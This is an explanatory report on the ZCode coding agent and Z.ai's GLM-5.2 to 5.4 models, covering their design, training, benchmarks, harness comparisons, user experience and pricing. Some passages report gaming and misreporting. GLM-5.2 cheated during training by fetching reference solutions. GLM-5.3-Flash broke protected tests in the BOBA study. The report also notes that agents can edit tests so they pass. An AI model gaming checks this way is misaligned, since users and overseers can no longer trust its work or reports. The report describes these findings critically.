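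MiniMax recommends that users of its own agent reduce confirmations only for trusted, low-risk routines, and manually approve deleting, overwriting, uploading and sending messages. Confirmation is most valuable for these actions because most of them are hard or impossible to undo. ZCode's modes don't separate actions by risk in quite this way, since Auto Edit treats a test run and a database deletion alike as commands. A user can get fairly close to MiniMax's recommendation by staying in Auto Edit, allowing a few harmless command patterns for the project and answering the remaining prompts one at a time.

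## What does the GLM-5.2 model contribute?

GLM-5.2 makes the decisions that ZCode's harness carries out. Z.ai published the model's weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. ZCode's main model is now GLM-5.4, so GLM-5.2's results apply to the product as launched in July.

### Why some sources count 753 billion parameters

An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token. GLM-5.2 uses only some of them because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, the first three of the model's 78 layers have no experts. Each of the other 75 has 256 experts, from which the router selects eight per token, plus one more that processes every token.

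Z.ai's GitHub page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists the model as "744B-A40B", meaning it has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion for each token. Each token takes roughly a twentieth of the computation it would in a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. But the next token may need different parameters, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory, and almost no personal computer has enough.

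Other sources, including Z.ai's own model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, give 753 billion. The difference almost certainly comes from one extra layer. According to SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, the published files contain 753,329,940,480 parameters, and the configuration lists a "multi-token prediction" layer in addition to the 78. Each expert has about 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37.7 million parameters, based on the published dimensions. If the extra layer has the usual 257 experts, they total 9.7 billion parameters, and the layer's other parts bring it to roughly 10 billion. That leaves about 743 billion for the rest of the model, close to the headline figure.

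To speed up generation, the extra layer drafts several tokens ahead. The main model then checks the draft in one pass and keeps the part it accepts. GLM-5.2 accepts an average of 5.47 tokens at a time, compared with 4.56 for GLM-5.1, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### The million-token window

GLM-5.2's context window holds 1,048,576 tokens, about five times as many as GLM-5.1's. Long windows are difficult because of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Standard attention grows with the square of the length, so a conversation ten times as long needs a hundred times as much computation.

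Since GLM-5, Z.ai's models have used a technique called DeepSeek Sparse Attention to reduce the computation attention requires. A small component called the indexer scores all earlier tokens and selects the 2,048 most relevant, and the main attention step uses only those. When the context window is full, that is one token in 512. The indexer still has to compare every token with all earlier ones. Each comparison takes little computation, but the total is substantial at a million tokens.

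GLM-5.2 reduces this computation with IndexShare, which runs the indexer in one layer out of four and reuses its selection in the other three. Reusing the selection should lose little, because an earlier study found that indexers in neighbouring layers had 70 to 100 per cent of their chosen tokens in common. Z.ai reports 2.9 times less computation per token with a full context of one million tokens. Raschka cautions that this doesn't make the model 2.9 times faster, partly because the memory needed to store a long conversation doesn't shrink in proportion.

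Z.ai calls the million-token window "solid", but a model can accept that many tokens without using them well. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the earlier model, describes sparse attention as "lossless by construction", but its measurements at 128,000 tokens are more mixed. The sparse version did better on one reading test (86.0 against 79.7) and worse on another that requires combining facts from several passages (63.0 against 66.3). Accuracy on web-search tasks also fell substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens. Removing old search results from the conversation raised GLM-5's score on one such test from 55.3 to 62.0 per cent.

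GLM-5.2 may well do better, since Z.ai trained it for longer contexts. But Z.ai gave it 400,000 tokens or fewer in most of its own coding tests at launch, so those tests provide little evidence about the upper half of the window. It is probably still a good idea for ZCode users to start a new conversation for a new task, even when the old one has room left.

### High and Max effort

GLM-5.2 can write out its reasoning before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much it writes. The setting has two levels, High and Max, and developers can also turn the reasoning off. Max is the default, and Z.ai advises keeping it when reproducing benchmark results.

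More reasoning uses more tokens and takes longer. On Z.ai Code Bench, a private test of coding agents, GLM-5.2 scored 23.4 per cent at the Max reasoning level and wrote about 96,000 tokens per task. The newer GLM-5.3 scored 31.4 per cent at High with about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5 per cent at Max with about 75,000. GLM-5.3 therefore used about 50 per cent more tokens at Max than at High and scored about three percentage points higher, which seems reasonable for a hard bug but not for routine work.

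### Training on long tasks

The GLM-5 report gives the fullest account of how Z.ai trains its models to work as agents. Its researchers built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software projects in nine programming languages. They started from reported problems that a programmer had later fixed. An automated process installed each project and looked for tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, as well as tests that passed both times.

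Tests can grade the model's practice at repairing code. If a calendar program rejects February 29, for example, a test for that date fails until the model repairs the code, and tests for other dates show whether the repair broke anything else. Because no person has to grade the attempts, the model can practise at a scale that human reviewers couldn't match. The practice also closely resembles the model's work in ZCode. Z.ai added several thousand command-line tasks.

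The model learned from these environments through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. Long tasks waste processor time, because if one attempt takes five minutes and another takes two hours, the processors that finish early sit idle until the last attempt ends. Z.ai's asynchronous system avoids this wait by having some processors generate attempts continuously while others update the model and periodically send back the new version.

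The drawback is that an older version of the model may have produced part of a long attempt, so its actions no longer reflect what the current version would do. For each token, the system therefore calculates the ratio

*r* = (probability under the current model) / (probability when the token was generated).

If *r* falls outside a set range around 1, training ignores that token. The system also discards attempts that began too many versions ago and attempts that failed because the practice environment crashed.

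In an earlier training stage, Z.ai kept the wrong steps in its example sessions but did not train GLM-5 to imitate them. The model could thus learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

Not all of this carries over to GLM-5.2. Z.ai cites the GLM-5 report for the whole series and states that GLM-5.2 keeps sparse attention, with IndexShare added. Tabbit's summary of Z.ai's launch post lists the same reinforcement-learning framework, slime, and describes a step that combined more than ten specialised models into one. But the learning algorithm changed. GLM-5's training compared each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that Z.ai had to split the attempts into pieces, which made averages awkward to use. Z.ai therefore used a second model, a critic, to judge each attempt separately.

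Z.ai has not disclosed GLM-5.2's training data. It probably reused the 10,000 environments, but it doesn't appear to have confirmed this.

The DeepLearning.AI article also reports that GLM-5.2 cheated more often than GLM-5.1 during training, for instance by fetching a reference solution from GitHub instead of solving the problem. Z.ai added a filter that flagged suspicious actions, had another model judge them, and returned dummy data when they were attempts to cheat. This stops the model from benefiting from such cheating in training, but it might still take shortcuts in a user's project, so the advice about wording goals carefully in ZCode applies to GLM-5.2 too.

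### Results at launch

Z.ai's model card compares GLM-5.2 with its predecessor and with closed models. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Task | Who tested GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix reported problems in real projects | Z.ai | 62.1 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks on the command line | Z.ai | 81.0 | 63.5 | 85 | 84 |
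| DeepSWE | Carry out long programming tasks | Z.ai | 46.2 | 18 | 58 | 70 |
| NL2Repo | Build a whole project from a description | Z.ai | 48.9 | 42.7 | 69.7 | 50.7 |
| ProgramBench | Solve 200 hard programming problems | Z.ai | 63.7 | 50.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| FrontierSWE | Solve very hard engineering problems | Proximal | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small AI models by further training | The test's makers | 34.3 | 20.1 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
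| SWE-Marathon | Finish projects lasting many hours | Abundant AI | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Tool-Decathlon | Combine many outside tools | The test's official service | 48.2 | 40.7 | 59.9 | 55.6 |

The improvement over GLM-5.1 is large nearly everywhere, and it holds in the tests that outsiders ran. Among the closed models, Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 in all nine rows, by less than a point on FrontierSWE but by more than 20 on NL2Repo. GPT-5.5 beat it in five, with its biggest lead on DeepSWE. On SWE-Marathon, which comes closest to the long unattended jobs that Z.ai advertises, GLM-5.2 scored half as much as Opus 4.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, also beat it on Tool-Decathlon, with a score of 52.8.

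Small gaps in the table mean little. The rivals' scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench are all whole numbers, which suggests that Z.ai took them from published results instead of running those models itself. The harness also changes the scores, sometimes by several points.

PostTrainBench tests agents on an ordinary AI research job, making small language models better at a set of tasks. Z.ai's card lists GLM-5.2 second, with 34.3 to Opus 4.8's 37.2. The DeepLearning.AI article has the same score for GLM-5.2 but only 34.1 for Opus 4.8, which puts GLM-5.2 first. Perhaps the test's makers updated their results in between. By August, Z.ai was reporting 31.7 for GLM-5.2, so a 0.2-point lead is too small to rank the two models.

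The table also omits Anthropic's strongest models of the time. As The Decoder explained, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch and never released Mythos broadly. Fable 5 appears on Code Arena's web-development board, where people vote on the models' work. It led with 1,654 points, and GLM-5.2 came second with 1,593, ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 61-point gap means voters would prefer GLM-5.2's work to Fable 5's about 41 per cent of the time. This was probably GLM-5.2's most impressive result, though it measures the ability to build attractive, working web pages more than the ability to repair a large existing codebase.

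The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Opus 4.8 scored 56, GPT-5.5 scored 55, and the next open-weight models scored 44. These scores seem a fair summary of the model in June, when it was clearly the best that anyone could download but somewhat behind the best closed models.

### GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4

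Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. It scored 66.9 on DeepSWE, up from GLM-5.2's 46.2, which put it ahead of Opus 4.8 and just behind Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

GLM-5.2 also looked weaker on newer tests than it had in June. It had scored 81.0 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, which had become too easy to separate the leading models. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3.

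GLM-5.3 also improved faster than Z.ai expected at finding and exploiting security flaws. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4. Z.ai at first offered GLM-5.3 only through its own services and promised to release the weights within two weeks. The weights are now public, and the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and accepts images and video as well as text. TechNode reports that Z.ai let developers try it anonymously under the name Ox Alpha before publishing it.

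GLM-5.4 followed on November 23 and kept the million-token window. Its main novelty is a "Loop Transformer" design, in which a group of layers runs several times for each token and refines its own earlier output (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*, quoting Z.ai). This gives the model the depth of a larger network without more parameters to store, but each pass through the loop takes time.

ZCode offered GLM-5.4 from the first day, according to *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Developers got general access on December 2, at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Z.ai says it will publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening", without giving a date.

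| Model | Weights in early December 2026 | Role in ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public | Main model at the July launch |
| GLM-5.3 | Public | Available |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Public | Available, and the default for built-in subagents under GLM-5.4 |
| GLM-5.4 | Planned, not yet public | Current main model |

GLM-5.2 is missing from the models listed in *ZCode*, a profile of the application on the tracking site Amplifying, so new users may no longer see it in the menu.

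### Where GLM stands in December 2026

In August, GLM-5.3 was among the best open-weight models, scoring 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with Kimi K3. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. It scored 55, against 44 for Kimi K3 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026). Kimi K3's score fell by 16 points in two months, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the scale. If GLM-5.3 is still about level with Kimi K3 on the new scale, it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by roughly 11 points.

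The best closed models are even further ahead. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind them in early December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was 93 days on December 3.

GLM-5.4 is harder to assess. Z.ai claims that it performs like a model with two to three trillion parameters, although it has only about 750 billion. But as 송 (2026) pointed out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, the published figures behind that comparison come from a model with 30 billion parameters. The loop design may work just as well at 25 times the size, but results from a small model can't establish that. Willison gave GLM-5.4 his usual light-hearted test, drawing a pelican riding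 a bicycle, and found the result similar in quality to GLM-5.3's, but this doesn't measure coding ability. GLM-5.4 is probably better than GLM-5.3 at programming, but it is unclear whether it has caught up with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai has announced that a much larger model will follow soon.

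## How well does ZCode perform on real programming work?

ZCode's results depend on both the model and the harness, and a single score doesn't show how much each contributes. If GLM-5.2 fixes 60 of 100 bugs when running in ZCode, it might have fixed just as many in Claude Code. To find out what ZCode adds, a tester has to run the same model on the same tasks in both harnesses. Z.ai has published one figure from such a comparison, and there seems to be no independent comparison. Researchers have run GLM models in several other harnesses.

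### How much a harness changes the score

Some published score gaps between harnesses are very large. *Position* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of coding benchmarks, cites the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 scores at least 20 percentage points higher in some harnesses than in others. But different teams submit those entries, and their settings may differ. Scores also depend on how the harness is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) mentions a harness that scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

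A better harness can help a lot when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a model with a 20,480-token window on 169 tasks. The model solved 43 with the full conversation in its context, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened when the work stalled or repeated itself. ZCode has similar features, but GLM-5.2's window is about 50 times larger, so they probably matter much less on ordinary tasks.

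The gaps are smaller in more controlled tests. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the pass rate changed by at most 8 points when only the harness changed. The study ran each combination of model and harness only once, so some of that difference may be luck, since a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on an identical run.

Liu and Han dealt with this by repeating runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The tasks were 45 of the hardest in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. Switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did repeating the same run. Switching the model changed 26 per cent.

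There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a long reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. So a harness that suits one model may do badly with another, which is the best argument for Z.ai building its own harness for GLM-5.2.

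Two studies of other companies' models, though, found no clear benefit from running a model in its own company's harness. Liu and Han ran a DeepSeek model in DeepSeek's harness, where it solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, the same number as in its first run in Claude Code. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 per cent in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 per cent in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 per cent in OpenAI's and 54.4 per cent in the neutral one. The uncertainty was several points either way, so the study could have missed a small advantage.

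### GLM models in other harnesses

Each of three comparisons tests one GLM model in different harnesses. Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash twice in each of their harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on 642 repaired tasks from an older benchmark. SemiAnalysis lists two of Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.2. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model and test | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Other harness |
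|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hard tasks, two runs | 48.9, 42.2 | 44.4, 40.0 | 40.0, 40.0 | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Not tested | 95.6 | 96.4 | Pi: 96.6 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Terminus-2: 81.0 |

Claude Code has the highest average in the first row, 5.6 points above OpenCode, but the lead means little because Claude Code's two runs differ by 6.7 points. None of the differences in the second row is statistically significant. The test may be too easy to reveal a difference, since GLM-5.3 solves nearly every task in all three harnesses. But the results were also close on the 51 hardest tasks, where it solved 43 in mini-SWE-agent and 44 in each of the others.

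Dan and colleagues also isolated the model's effect by running different models in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. Kimi K3 solved 97.5 per cent of the tasks, GLM-5.3 95.6 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 87.2 per cent. The choice between these models affects the results far more than the choice of harness for GLM-5.3.

Results may differ on long jobs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports tests of agents on chains of successive requests. Four models each had a pass rate in mini-SWE-agent at least as high as in any of three other harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash stood out for breaking protected tests, which its changes should have left passing. It did so at a rate of 26 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and between 36 and 62 per cent in the other three harnesses.

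ZCode wasn't among those harnesses, so its rate could be better or worse. The result still matters to its users because ZCode's built-in subagents use GLM-5.3-Flash by default under GLM-5.4. Someone who leaves ZCode working on a series of changes should run the whole test suite at the end, not only the tests for the last change.

A smaller benchmark shows most clearly which tasks suit GLM-5.2. *GLM 5.2* (2026), a report on the GitHub site suyoumo, covers the model's runs in OpenCode in June. The model did well on contained repairs, solving all four tasks in one group from vuls, a security scanner, and 15 of 20 across two groups from the book catalogue Open Library. It solved none of nine tasks from the web browser qutebrowser and none of five from the music server Navidrome.

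The report's explanation is that GLM-5.2 often makes the obvious edit but misses other code that depends on it. A new login method, for example, may need changes to the database, the server and the settings page, and the feature fails if the model misses one. This explanation seems plausible, but the groups are small and the projects differ in many other ways.

GLM-5.2 ranked first in that benchmark, with 140 successes in 453 attempts, or 31 per cent. A stricter check rejected 39 of those successes, so more than a quarter were wrong or at least doubtful. Without them, the success rate is 22 per cent.

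### Z.ai's claim of a 2.39 per cent advantage

According to Daily News' *Zhipu AI Upgrades ZCode Coding Harness with Agentic Features and Quota Resets*, Z.ai claimed on August 11, 2026, that GLM-5.2 had a 2.39 per cent higher overall pass rate in ZCode than in Claude Code. The claim accompanied the upgrade that formally introduced Goal mode. The article, which appears to be an automated summary, doesn't give the two pass rates, the number of tasks or the kind of work. Yicai's report on the same upgrade omits the figure.

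It is also unclear whether "2.39 per cent" is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If Claude Code's pass rate was 60 per cent, ZCode's would be 61.4 per cent in the first case and 62.4 per cent in the second. The figure is probably in percentage points, because Liu and Han, who cite a post that Z.ai published that day on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, describe the gain as 2.4 points.

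The 2.39-point difference is given to two decimal places, but a single task in a test of only 42 could produce it. Solving 26 tasks would score 61.90 per cent, and solving 27 would score 64.29 per cent. Z.ai may well have used many more tasks.

Without the sample size, nobody can calculate how likely the gap is to be chance. It is possible to work out how many tasks Z.ai would have needed. Suppose the two harnesses are equally good, each runs the same *n* tasks once, and a share *d* of the tasks passes in one harness but not in the other. Chance alone then produces a gap with a standard deviation of about

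√(*d*/*n*).

With *d* at 13 per cent, as in Liu and Han's hard tasks, the results are as follows.

| Number of tasks | Standard deviation of the gap | Probability of a gap of at least 2.39 points, in either direction, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1 points | 64% |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 51% |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 35% |
| 500 | 1.6 points | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 4% |
| 2,000 | 0.8 points | 0.3% |

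With 100 tasks, two equally good harnesses would differ by this much about half the time. Z.ai would have needed about 870 tasks to reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, or about 470 if only 7 per cent of outcomes differed, as happened with one DeepSeek model on easier tasks. If the gain was a relative increase from a base of 60 per cent, Z.ai would have needed about 2,400 tasks. Repeating each task several times would also help, but neither Daily News nor Liu and Han mention repeats.

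Even with a large sample, the comparison could be unfair. Claude Code needs some configuration to work well with GLM. Copes delays Claude Code's summaries and also lengthens its timeout so that slow requests don't end too early. With the default settings, Claude Code might fail a few tasks because of problems a user could quickly fix. Z.ai could also have tuned ZCode on tasks similar to those in the test.

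A small advantage is plausible, since Z.ai can adjust both the model and the harness, but the published figure is weak evidence for it. The advantage would also be hard to notice, because a developer who gives the agent ten tasks a day would get about one extra success every four working days.

### What people found when they used it

The best documented hands-on trial is by Copes, who used ZCode to look for improvements to the latest post on his website. He ran GLM-5.3 at Low effort, called its suggestions useful, and found the application fast. But this was a light trial, because the agent didn't have to change any code or pass any tests.

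Copes concluded that ZCode was "a useful second tool today" but not an obvious replacement for his main one. He wouldn't move a critical workflow to such a new application. His site invites sponsors, but he mentions no payment from Z.ai.

The first users were less happy with the application. The personal notes titled *ZCode* summarise a July discussion on the programming forum Hacker News. Some participants found that GLM-5.2 compared well with Claude Opus on certain tasks, including security work that Opus refuses to do, but was noticeably slower. They also complained that the application was sluggish and copied existing tools without adding new ideas. Some got the connection error `write EPIPE`, which appears when a program tries to send data over a connection that the other side has closed.

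MCP Directory's July review quotes a Reddit user who ran many agents on GLM-5.2 at Max effort. The user said they worked on goals all day "without issues" and needed less supervision than the user's Claude sessions. Another user's task used about 55 million tokens, which was 27 per cent of a weekly quota. Others noticed that GLM-5.2 reasoned in Chinese but wrote its summaries in English, which matters only to users who want to follow the reasoning.

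None of these users ran the same task in two harnesses with the same model, so their comparisons with Claude mix the effects of the model and the harness. MCP Directory cites a test by the security company Semgrep of how well AI tools find a flaw that lets one user open another user's records, for instance by changing a number in a web address. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and Claude Code 28 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models, so both the model and the harness probably differed here too. Semgrep cautioned that this was "one task, one dataset, one run".

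Dragos is the most enthusiastic of the reviewers. He calls ZCode the free agent he keeps coming back to, mainly because of Goal mode. He discloses that he may earn a commission from purchases through referral links in his review, but he also corrected two errors about Claude Code in his comparison table. He gives no success rate for Goal mode, so his enthusiasm is better evidence that the feature is convenient than that it finishes difficult work correctly.

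### Speed and reliability

Copes found the application fast, while the Hacker News participants found it sluggish. ZCode may have improved, because Copes wrote in late August or later, after nearly two months of frequent updates. They may also have used different computers or worked on projects of different sizes. Dragos warns that ZCode can lag when it first indexes a very large repository, and reports that version 3.17.2 largely fixed stuttering replies in long conversations.

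A smoother application doesn't make the model on Z.ai's servers reply faster. None of the reviewers timed the same task in ZCode and a rival, so "noticeably slower" is about as precise as the evidence on speed gets. That description applies to GLM-5.2 in July, not GLM-5.4.

The bugs were fairly typical of a young application, though some were serious. In version 3.15.1, the "Restart to Update" button could hang in a loop on macOS and Linux, and users had to force-quit the application until Z.ai fixed the bug in version 3.15.3. Until version 3.17.2, ZCode could silently overwrite a corrupted configuration file, destroying settings the user might have recovered. An agent meant to run overnight has to be more dependable, because nobody is there to notice when it hangs.

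Z.ai has often fixed bugs within weeks. But frequent releases can introduce new faults, and the updater loop was especially awkward because it blocked the normal way to get the fix. In July, MCP Directory advised teams not to tie their workflow to a particular version. A team that depends on ZCode could reasonably wait a few days before installing each update.

### Public pull requests

The largest body of visible work done with ZCode is on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which someone with the necessary rights can merge, or accept. Amplifying's *ZCode* profile counted 2,119 public pull requests attributed to ZCode by November 22, 2026, up from 1,354 on October 18, an increase of about 150 a week.

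Each merged pull request counts the same, but the work varies widely. One replaced a full sort with a faster way of picking the highest-scoring items, and another added a Brazilian Portuguese translation to a program's interface.

It is also incomplete, because Amplifying finds pull requests through labels that identify ZCode as a contributor. This misses private projects and any work that developers submit without the label. A label also doesn't prove that ZCode wrote all of the code. The contributors may not be typical users, and only 115 people opened the 432 most recent pull requests in the sample.

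Project owners merged 83.9 per cent of ZCode's pull requests between September 21 and November 15, down from 91.7 per cent between August 10 and October 4. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because 93.7 per cent of the merged changes in the later snapshot had no review record on GitHub. In a separate sample, 25 per cent had a review by another person.

In a sample of 120 pull requests from August, the median time from opening to merging was 20 minutes, and about 11 minutes for those without a review. Many developers were probably merging their own agent's work into their own projects. Such a merge shows only that the person who requested the change was satisfied with it at the time.

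The fall in the merge rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. The agent may have produced worse code, or more people may have used it on projects with stricter standards for accepting changes. About 61 per cent of the merged changes in Amplifying's sample touched a test file, which is mildly encouraging, although an agent can edit a test to make it pass. Amplifying doesn't track how many of the changes developers later had to repair or undo, which would be a better measure.

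## What does ZCode cost to use, and how much does it save?

ZCode is free to download, but the model it runs on usually isn't free to use. Users can subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan, pay Z.ai by the token through its API, or enter an API key bought from another company. Only the Coding Plan has a fixed price. In mid-November 2026, Amplifying's *ZCode* profile still described the application as free and the model as paid.

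### The GLM Coding Plan

Z.ai's product page, *ZCode*, listed three tiers on July 1, each with a 10 per cent discount. In June, ProPakistani (2026) reported lower prices for annual payment.

| Tier | List price per month | Promotional price, July 1 | Per month with annual billing | Usage at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $18 | $16.20 | $12.60 | Base allowance |
| Pro | $72 | $64.80 | $50.40 | 5 times Lite |
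| Max | $160 | $144 | $112 | 20 times Lite |

The list prices are probably the same in December. Z.ai's documentation for the plan, *Overview*, still gave $18 as the starting price in the autumn, but didn't list prices for Pro and Max. Z.ai's prices in China are also roughly the same as the list prices. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*, reported in September that the Pro tier there had risen from 149 to 538 yuan a month. 金融界's *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026), a machine-written article, adds that Lite rose from 49 to 118 yuan and Max from 469 to 1,078. At Ma's exchange rate, the new prices are about $17 for Lite, $79 for Pro and $159 for Max. Discounts change often, and Z.ai shows the final price only at checkout.

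Older price lists can be badly out of date. Lushbinary's *GLM 5.2 API & Pricing* (2026) listed the three tiers at about $3, $15 and $80 in mid-June, two weeks before the product page showed $18, $72 and $160.

### Credits and peak hours

At launch, Z.ai measured usage in prompts, meaning requests from the user. A Lite subscriber could send about 80 in five hours and 400 in a week, and Z.ai estimated that each would trigger 15 to 20 calls to the model. GLM-5.2 used up the quota three times as fast at peak hours, which cut the five-hour limit to about 27 prompts. HyScaler's *GLM's Coding Plan* noted that a promotion kept GLM-5.2 at the normal rate at other times, and that it would otherwise count double.

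A prompt is a poor unit for an agent, because "fix this typo" and "rewrite the payment system" each count as one. On July 30, Z.ai replaced prompts with credits for new subscribers, as it explained in its *Plan Update Announcement* (2026). Lite now includes 2,000 credits per five hours and 10,000 per week. Pro has six times as many and Max fourteen times, so Max is no longer worth twenty Lite plans. (金融界 describes the weekly credits as monthly, which appears to be a mistake.)

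For GLM-5.3, the number of credits a task uses is

(6.9 × new input tokens + 1.7 × cached input tokens + 24 × output tokens) / 10,000.

Cached input is text that Z.ai's servers have recently processed and can reuse. GLM-5.3-Flash uses about a third as many credits, and a web search uses 1.2. Subscribers who request GLM-5.2 get GLM-5.3 instead.

Used credits return after five hours, and the weekly allowance resets every seven days from the date of purchase. Because the weekly allowance is five times the five-hour allowance, someone who keeps hitting the five-hour limit could use up the week's credits in little more than a day. A subscriber who runs out has to wait. According to HyScaler, Z.ai doesn't charge extra use to the subscriber's account balance, which prevents surprise bills but can halt an overnight task.

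Tasks use half as many credits outside peak hours, which are 14:00 to 18:00 Singapore time, Monday to Friday.

Subscribers got 50 per cent more usage of GLM-5.4 when it joined the plan, except those on the oldest version of the plan, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). If GLM-5.4 uses credits at the same rate as GLM-5.3, a Lite subscriber can use it each week as much as 15,000 credits would normally allow.

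### The launch offer and what replaced it

The July trial probably gave new users up to five million tokens a day for five days, or 25 million in all, as The Decoder described. Shen reported five million free tokens without giving a period, which looks like the same offer with "per day" left out. In August, MindStudio also described a daily allowance, with several million tokens a day over several days, shared between GLM-5.3 and the older GLM-5-Turbo. The split between models seems to belong to the August version.

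The extra 50 per cent of usage for existing subscribers lasted through July.

In August, Z.ai ran a weekend offer of 100 million free tokens for new ZCode users. According to MindStudio, the offer appeared to exclude people with a paid plan and was unlikely to cover those who had opened an account for an earlier GLM model. From September 3 to October 7, paying subscribers could use GLM-5.3-Flash in ZCode without limit between 23:00 and 09:00. If those hours are in Singapore time, as the peak hours are, they ran from 11:00 to 21:00 in New York. For the last two weeks of that period, Z.ai also charged off-peak rates all day.

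New subscribers who paid by the quarter or the year could also get 20 or 30 per cent off until August 15, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026). Anyone who chose ZCode because of one of these offers will probably pay more later.

### What a task costs by the token

At launch, GLM-5.2's API cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, about 40 per cent more than GLM-5 in February. Z.ai has kept the price since, and *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the same rates for GLM-5.4 on December 3.

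The Gomoku demonstration used 89,000 tokens. If they had all been input, the game would have cost $0.12, and if they had all been output, $0.39. The true figure must be near the bottom of that range, because the code came to only about 7,000 tokens. With 80,000 input and 9,000 output tokens, the cost is

0.08 × $1.40 + 0.009 × $4.40 = $0.15.

Caching lowers this further, because Z.ai's servers can store the results of processing the repeated conversation and process only the new text. Z.ai charges $0.26 per million tokens for cached input, 81 per cent less than for new input. If 85 per cent of the Gomoku input came from the cache, the game cost about $0.07.

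The saving depends heavily on how long the session lasts. If a conversation starts with *s* tokens and each step adds *a* more, the share of input from the cache over *n* calls is at most

1 − (*s* + *a*(*n* − 1)) / (*ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2).

If the first call sends 10,000 tokens and each later call resends the previous input plus 2,000 new tokens, repeated tokens make up 85 per cent of all input over ten calls, 96 per cent over fifty and 98 per cent over a hundred.

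In its documentation, Z.ai estimates how many tokens each plan provides at assumed cache rates of 95, 96 and 98 per cent, but it doesn't claim that ZCode achieves any of them. Based on the formula, 98 per cent seems realistic for a long, uninterrupted session but too high for a short one.

Caches also fail in ordinary use. They work only while the beginning of the conversation stays identical, so summarizing older messages or switching to another model forces the servers to process the text again. Stored results expire if the conversation sits idle for too long.

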